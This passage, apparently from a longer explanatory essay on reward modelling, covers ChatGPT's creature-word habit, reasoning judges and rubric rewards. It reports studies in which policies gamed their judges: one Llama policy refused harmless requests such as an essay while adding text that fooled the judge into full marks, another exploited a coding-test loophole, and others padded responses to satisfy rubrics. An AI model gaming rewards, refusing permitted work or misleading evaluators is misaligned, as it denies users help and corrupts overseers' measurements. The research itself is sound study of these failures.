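The difficulty is deciding which replies judge the response. *WildReward* (2026) grades users' follow-up messages on a five-point scale to train reward models. "Okay, next question" counts as neutral, while a high mark requires clear enthusiasm or satisfaction. If a message is unclear, the grading model may judge the response itself, and the label then no longer comes from the user. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first checks whether a reaction is a clear judgment, and excludes sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. Filters like these would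 remove many polite goodbyes, but they would keep sincere praise for a wrong answer, because that praise is a clear judgment.

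## Creature words in ChatGPT: a style reward that spread

A year after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had to explain why ChatGPT kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward that the company had designed for a playful writing style and applied only under one setting.

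### Where the words appeared

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how common the words were. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

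With GPT-5.4 the words became more common again, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered several preset personalities, one of them called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

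Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all others: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration doesn't show that training was responsible, because the prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often. SD Times' *OpenAI’s latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities* reports that the preset existed before GPT-5.1 under the name Nerd and that OpenAI kept it unchanged. Something else must have raised the numbers after that release, unless many more users had started choosing the preset. OpenAI suspected its training because the word had become more common from one model to the next.

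### What the audit found

OpenAI tested this suspicion by having Codex, its coding agent, compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs for the same task controls for differences between tasks, since a fantasy story will mention goblins more often than an answer about tax. GRPO also compares outputs for the same task during training.

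If the reward had nothing to do with the words, it would favour them in about half of the datasets by chance. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favour, and 21 coin flips produce 16 or more heads only about once in 75 tries. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely by chance. The size of the bonus remains unknown because the figure only counts datasets.

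Responses with goblins in them may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Deleting the word and scoring the response again would separate the two, but OpenAI reports no such test. For the spread of the word it makes little difference, since training reinforces incidental words too. For the repair it matters more. A reward for whimsy in general would let the policy swap goblins for some other creature, and OpenAI did find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tics. (Most of its frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

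OpenAI also does not say what produced the score. Mother Jones attributes it to high ratings from human evaluators, but OpenAI's post mentions no evaluators. A program could hardly tell whether a reply is nerdy, so the score probably came from a reward model or a judge.

The reward may have amplified a habit the models already had. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post about one user's chat logs, dates the first "gremlin" to November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to March 2025. The words seemed to appear when the user wrote casually. One person's logs are weak evidence, but OpenAI also says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

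### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common in responses without that prompt. The company attributes this spread to the weights that all the personalities share and to the reuse of rollouts as training data.

OpenAI executive Simo writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the model has the same capabilities under every preset and differs only in style. If the presets share one set of weights, a training step on a Nerdy response also changes the model behind the other presets. The Nerdy reward can't discourage creature words under those presets, because it never scores their responses.

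OpenAI measured the rate of creature words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the two rates rose in nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, the share of responses containing "goblin" might rise from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Both shares triple, but the first gains 2 percentage points and the second only 0.02. One simple explanation is that training raised the word's log-probability by a similar amount under every prompt, since adding 1.1 to a log-probability triples the probability whatever its starting value. A habit can therefore spread to every setting but seem confined to the one where it was already most common.

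OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" the Nerdy reward caused the increase elsewhere. Another reward might have mildly favoured creature words under all prompts. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out, but OpenAI gives no figures for the other rewards. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one without the Nerdy reward, and count the creature words in both, but OpenAI reports no such retraining.

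Reusing rollouts can carry a habit from one model to the next. Developers pick good rollouts and use them as example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose 2% of all rollouts mention a goblin, but 3% of the selected ones do. A model that learns to reproduce the selected answers will start at about 3%, and if the next selection favours the word just as strongly, its successor will start at 4.5%. If developers save the answers without the Nerdy prompt, the model can also learn the habit for conversations that don't use that prompt.

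OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, how many came from Nerdy rollouts, or which system prompts went with them. The search therefore supports the idea of a loop but doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

### A test on small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) used mentions of goblins to study when a habit stays tied to the prompt under which a model learned it. They told Qwen3-4B to mention a goblin in every answer to a set of ordinary requests. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on those answers, using a different system prompt for each training run. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, the experiment is more informative about reused rollouts than about the Nerdy reward.

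When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the prompt was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under others.

The proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a bland prompt changes behaviour everywhere because the prompt evokes something close to this default, while training under an unusual prompt mainly changes a more distant persona. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

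On this evidence, a habit rewarded under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have stayed mostly under that prompt. Two further results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. The first is that the habit spread more when models already had it. When models learned the goblin habit only under specific prompts, they mentioned goblins in 0.4% of responses under other prompts. When they had already learned it with no system prompt, further training under the specific prompts raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If ChatGPT already used creature words by default, it may have been in a milder version of the second situation.

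The other result comes from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a rule-based reward with a loophole that let the policy supply its own test. After training under an expert programmer prompt, the model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. However, the habit that spread was cheating on a test rather than favouring a metaphor, and the programmer prompt was less eccentric than ChatGPT's nerdy mentor prompt.

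In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues propose containing such habits by applying a KL penalty to the model's responses with no system prompt, instead of under the training prompt. For Qwen3-4B trained as a helpful assistant, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. In the programming experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated the cheating and kept most of the accuracy gain under the training prompt. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but lost most of that gain.

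### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March 2026. The release note, in a copy on devicebase, gives simpler options and better responses as the reasons and doesn't mention goblins. GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. If former Nerdy users had begun to see goblins only as often as everyone else, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. But removing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model had learned to do without the prompt remained.

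OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. These changes address both the shared weights and the reuse of rollouts, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset in ChatGPT, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even without Nerdy. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning or the supervised data contributed more.

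When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed the creature words, and OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice. It suppresses the words only where developers include it, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove it. OpenAI's post gives no results for a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so it doesn't show how well removing the reward worked.

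### Habits that no word search will find

Outsiders struggled to reproduce the goblin habit, even though the word is easy to count. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, describes an hour of experiments with five GPT models. Its author asked each model ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, only two of the 50 responses mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.5. If a habit shows up in 1% of responses, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time, but the author took the result as evidence against human feedback training as the cause. The post also quotes Arena, a site where people compare chat models, which confirmed the pattern from its much larger traffic.

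Although OpenAI had all of ChatGPT's traffic, it needed someone to suggest the word to look for. A text search could then sort the outputs for the audit, but it can't detect traits such as sounding more certain than the evidence allows or leaving out an option the user would dislike. OpenAI could audit those traits the same way by having a judge mark the responses that show them, but someone would have to suspect the trait first, and the judge would make mistakes.

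We also can't use the goblins to estimate how quickly a harmful habit would spread. A creature metaphor rarely makes an answer wrong or unsafe, so rewards for correctness and safety do little to discourage it. By contrast, OpenAI's primary reward was holding flattery in check before the GPT-4o update. But a reward can only discourage a habit it detects, and all of the rewards could easily miss slight overconfidence.

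## Judges that reason: a stronger reward and a new way to fail

A reward model can't spend longer on a difficult case, and it gives no reasons for its scores. Researchers have therefore developed generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment before giving a score or verdict. A reasoning judge works through the case at length before judging it, as models do when they solve maths problems.

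The success of reinforcement learning in maths also suggested a way to train such judges. A program can check whether a judge picked the same response as the labeller, so a judge can learn from a rule-based reward that treats preference labels as the correct answers. If a label is wrong, the judge is rewarded for picking the wrong response.

### Training a judge to write before it scores

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, an early reasoning judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The judge writes principles relevant to the prompt, critiques each response against them, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

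The judge's training has two stages. In the first, a language model judges labelled responses several times, and the judge learns to reproduce the attempts that picked the right response. The researchers drop any prompt on which every attempt was right, because it is too easy. In the second, the judge is trained with GRPO and receives a reward of +1 when it gives the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

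The written assessment varies from one attempt to the next, so developers can run the judge many times and add up the scores. A single score has only ten possible values, so ties are common, whereas the sum of 32 scores can range from 32 to 320. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 on four accuracy tests with one judgement and 71.0 with 32. It reached 72.8 when a second model first discarded the less reliable half of the judgements. An ordinary reward model built from the same base model averaged 68.6, although it scored 66.7 on the test with checkable answers, compared with 59.8 for DeepSeek-GRM.

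*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a judge that sorts prompts into two kinds. It solves maths and code problems itself before comparing the responses, while for chat it writes its own weighted criteria. It first learns from about 8,700 judgements by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, and then trains with GRPO, using the same +1 and −1 rewards as DeepSeek's judge.

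On a test question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a judge trained by reinforcement learning alone preferred a long list for being clear and comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, identified some items on the list as not typical of the disease, and chose the other response. The largest RM-R1 judge averaged 81.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for a judge trained on the same data to give only the verdict.

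These results measure accuracy on existing responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues left using their judge in reinforcement learning to future work.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested what happens when reasoning judges supply the reward (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). They followed the design of the gold-reward experiments. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights. It scored responses from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

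Judges without reasoning learned to output the score straight away. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that is off by one point earns a reward of 0.99, and one that is off by five earns 0.69. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format, and malformed judgements fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

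Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores during training |
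|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |

Nearly every policy ended up with close to the maximum score from its own judge. With judges that didn't reason, gold scores rose and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

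The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B judge without reasoning did, yet policies trained against it reached far higher gold scores. Its agreement was also almost the same as that of the 8B judge in the last row, whose policies declined in gold score. Agreement on existing responses therefore didn't predict whether training a policy against a judge would raise its gold score.

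Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that generated about 980 tokens per assessment trained policies with higher gold scores than one that generated about 200, and a judge that generated about 43 did worst. Very small judges benefited less from reasoning. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge still peaked and then declined, though less severely than those trained with a 1.7B judge that didn't reason.

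### High scores for refusing to help

Gold scores rose slowly under the reasoning judges until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed quickly. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had started refusing harmless requests and adding text that led the judge to consider the refusal correct. One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused, and the gold judge gave its response 9 out of 9.

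The policy did this consistently in the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected. Early trials had already produced responses aimed at misleading the judge, so the gold judge's instructions included a rule against them. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The high gold scores aren't evidence that the policy learned to write better, because they came from refusals that were useless to the user. The slower rise earlier in training may reflect real improvement, but scores from a judge that gives such refusals full marks are poor evidence of that too.

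The same Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The benchmark uses a different judge, different prompts and comparisons instead of scores. Even so, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, second among the listed models to o3 (92.4%) and just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

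A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. But its responses included text that GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for the user's requirements, which put the competing response at a disadvantage. The leaderboard scores are therefore weak evidence that this 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 had nearly caught up with o3.

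The policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. A developer can't be sure whether a given training run will produce such a strategy.

### When two judges make the same mistake

Checking the training reward against a second judge can fail to reveal reward hacking. To see how, divide each judge's score for a response into its quality q, an error s that both judges make, and an error that only one of them makes:

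training judge's score = q + s + u

evaluating judge's score = q + s + v

The difference between the scores is u − v. The shared error s cancels out, so two judges can agree perfectly about a response that both badly overrate. If a policy finds responses with a large u, the training judge's score rises while the other judge's score stays flat or falls, and the problem is visible. If it finds responses with a large s, both scores rise, as they would if the responses had improved.

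The failure seems to have been visible with the non-reasoning judges and hidden with the reasoning judges. One plausible explanation is that the smaller judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses when they learned to reproduce its reasoning. The reasoning judges that skipped this stage trained policies whose gold scores fell, which fits this explanation. However, those judges may also have reasoned less well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possibilities.

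GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so judges can share a weakness without copying each other. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) likewise found that wrong answers a policy had learned to get past one judge also got past judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A strict panel of all three still accepted 55% of them, and training against the panel didn't solve the problem. As with the ensembles of reward models that Coste and colleagues tested, a panel helps only where its members disagree.

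Shared errors can also make judges too harsh. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes judges that treat a whole kind of correct answer as doubtful. A model trained with these judges then refuses to give such answers even though it has the knowledge to do so, and using a panel of judges does not remove the refusals.

A measure that doesn't depend on a judge can expose these errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer, and checked accuracy separately. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

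Stronger judges were harder to fool in these experiments, but even the best, with 7 billion parameters, went from accepting about a fifth of wrong answers to about half. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge wasn't the only obstacle. These judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and the models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

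### Choosing a judge by its benchmark score

Developers can't choose a judge or an ordinary reward model on benchmark accuracy alone. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and as a better guide to how well a model will pick the best of several responses than to how well it will work in reinforcement learning.

*R-Align* (2026) reports on two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. Average performance on general tasks, science, code and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

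Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few even help. It proposes measures of accuracy that account for the harm. These usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, blame how judges compare responses. Many judges can only compare responses in pairs, so ranking eight rollouts takes 28 comparisons. In the Meta and Yale study, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored each response separately. Judges that score responses separately often choose their criteria after reading each one. They may then score one response on warmth and another on detail, even though GRPO subtracts the average score from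 each, which treats the scores as measuring the same thing.

Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge, CE-RM-4B, writes its criteria from the prompt alone and applies them to every response. In a preliminary test with a larger judge, setting the criteria this way raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 1.0 point with four and 1.5 points with six. Hu and colleagues then used CE-RM-4B to train Qwen3-8B for 250 steps. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts rose from 14.4 to 49.1, compared with 39.9 when it was trained with a similar judge without shared criteria and 39.4 with a judge eight times as large.

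The comparison supports shared criteria, but it relies on Arena-Hard, whose judge the Llama policies had misled. Nothing suggests that Hu and colleagues' policy also misled the judge, though the score can't rule that out. A benchmark scored by a program or by people would be stronger evidence.

Reasoning doesn't always make a judge better for training, either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested judges of up to 14 billion parameters on a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the strongest was a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered without reasoning. The paper reports peak ratings and averages of the top five, which would hide a later collapse. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that larger non-reasoning judges led to higher peaks, so the two studies may differ mainly in whether they measure the best point of a run or its end.

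### What human readers would add

Someone who asked for an essay and got a refusal would notice the failure immediately. The researchers read the responses themselves, which served as a small human evaluation and overturned the conclusion they would have drawn from the gold scores. The pattern was so consistent that reading ten responses would probably have revealed it.

The paper reports no ratings by outside readers. Such ratings could show whether the Llama policy had improved before its gold scores rose sharply, and whether training with reasoning judges produces better responses than training with other judges when each run stops at its best point. These differences are likely to be small, and even 400 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on a win rate.

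Human raters also share some weaknesses with judges. The studies of sycophancy found that raters can prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one when they don't know the subject. To judge factual answers, they would need time and access to sources. They would also find more problems if they read the highest-scoring responses as well as a random sample, because when a policy has learned to exploit a shared error, the responses that exploit it will be among those with the highest scores.

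## Written criteria as rewards: what rubrics fix and what they miss

With a rubric, the judge doesn't have to give a response one overall mark. It answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the response, and a program turns the answers into a reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the rubric for the user panicking about tomorrow's presentation has four criteria (the rubric and both responses are invented). Response A is short and kind, and it suggests one practice run and two points for the audience to remember. Response B is four times as long and covers everything in the rubric, but then tells the user to stay up until 4 a.m. memorising every word.

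| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the situation is stressful | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a practice run | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests choosing the main points | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a way to calm nerves | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Response B gets full marks despite its bad advice because no criterion covers sleep. Some rubrics include criteria with negative weights, which give a response points for avoiding a fault, but the rubric's writer has to anticipate the fault. With a criterion of weight −4 for advice that would make the user lose sleep, A would score 12/14 (0.86) and B would score 10/14 (0.71).

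### What written criteria improve

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward on the same prompts. They showed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct responses of varying quality to 130,000 prompts from real conversations, asked it how the responses could fail, and had it write a checklist for each prompt. The same model then scored pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every checklist item. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a required word appears, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They then trained the 7B model on the resulting preference pairs with DPO.

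For comparison, two reward models also labeled the pairs, as did the same large judge without a checklist. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether a response follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general chat.

| Source of the labels | FollowBench | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
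| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 70.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 75.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Training on the judge's labels without a checklist lowered every score, so the judge's size can't explain the gains. Skywork still did best on both chat benchmarks. Checklists helped most where the user had stated requirements that a checklist item could restate, although on IFEval's strict scoring they only avoided the losses that the other methods caused.

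Using the programs and the judge together gave a higher FollowBench score than using the programs alone (73.6) or the judge alone (73.8). But when training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the programs raised the FollowBench score from 51.7 to 55.3.

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so a policy has less opportunity to find loopholes than in reinforcement learning. Even so, models in early experiments sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive information, and in a suitable tone.

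*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examines which scoring mistakes do the most damage in reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If β is 0.1, a reward of 1.0 gives a factor 148 times as large as a reward of 0.5, so the order of the best responses matters far more than the order of the rest.

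If the reward ranks the better half of all responses in reverse, strong optimisation leads the policy to produce responses of average quality, and its win rate against its starting point falls back to 50%. If the reward reverses the worse half instead, the policy still finds the best responses. This argument assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover biases such as a preference for length.

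A rubric written from the prompt alone often gives two strong responses the same score. In one study, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and refined the rubric to separate them, then did the same with the two responses that scored highest under the new rubric. In an example about a patient with serious symptoms, the refined rubric broke a tie by checking whether the response called for urgent imaging.

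They used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and compared it with Qwen3-8B, the finished chat model built on it. On medical prompts, the trained policy won 21.7% of comparisons with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of strong responses. On finance prompts, the figures were 37.2% and 49.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a strong model's responses won 25.8% on medical prompts and 26.0% on finance prompts, so training with the initial medical rubrics did worse than imitation. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

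GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons, so, as in the gold-reward experiments, the results don't show whether people would agree with its judgments. Even the refined rubrics gave the higher score to the response GPT-4.1 preferred in only 47.9% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

### When the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet

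A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which Scale AI published in May, measures these two failures separately.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own machine-written rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger but more expensive gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked responses against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. Measured against the panel's majority verdict, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria before training began, compared with 4.8% and 5.5%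 for gpt-oss-120b.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent new successes were errors by the judge. The true share may be higher, because a case counted as an error only if the whole panel agreed. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

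The types of error barely changed during training, so a sample of wrongly credited criteria would not have revealed that anything new was happening. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the response met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the response covered a related idea or the general topic but missed the specific point. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The judges were already instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so splitting criteria that have several parts into separate ones may work better than a stricter prompt.

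Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that requires no judge. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt when given the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had been given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

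### When the rubric omits what matters

The second failure appeared even with the stronger judge. The panel compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without them.

They also rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7, and only completeness improved.

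| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In a separate comparison, overall quality fell in all four runs. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. The better judge therefore reduced the damage considerably, but even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would not penalize a fault outside the rubric.

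The content of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a claim to be true or something to be absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by the weights, the rise added about 13.4 points to the reward and the fall subtracted about 0.2. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

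This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain with a different balance of criteria. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel may have weaknesses too. It applied individual criteria about as reliably as human experts, but that doesn't validate its overall preferences. For instance, it may have penalised length too heavily, though that would less easily explain the fall in factual correctness.

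An external benchmark can miss this failure if it also uses rubrics. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, did detect the first failure, as the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then declined. But the score of the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept rising to the end of the run, even though the panel, when judging without rubrics, preferred the starting model. Criteria that reward the presence of something make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so it also rewards completeness more than it penalises errors. The judge-free warning sign has the same limitation because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric.

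### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known errors in the reward. One judge scored responses against the rubric, and another checked only for a chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the feature was present.

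The researchers tried four features on each of two datasets and saw reward hacking in six of the eight runs. The table shows the training step at which the hacking began. They defined this as the point where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Rewarded feature | HealthBench | VerInstruct (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|
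| Blessing phrases | 68 | No hacking |
| Particular words | 91 | 116 |
| A particular format | No hacking | 301 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 478 |

Self-praise took much longer to spread, although the bonus was the same. This was because responses with self-praise were less likely than others to meet the rubric in the first 60 steps, whereas blessing phrases and the particular words were about as common in good responses as in bad ones. Training with the bonus for self-praise still lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while ordinary training raised it to 47.4. A short test run could easily have ended before this problem appeared.

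Arena-Hard did not reliably reveal the damage. The policy trained on VerInstruct with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus, even though it did much worse on a test of instruction following.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early and late responses, it placed the start within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the format spread gradually. Simpler monitors that examined one training step at a time missed three of the six cases. Each run contained only one planted bias, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms or how well it would separate several faults at once.

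### Leaving out criteria at random

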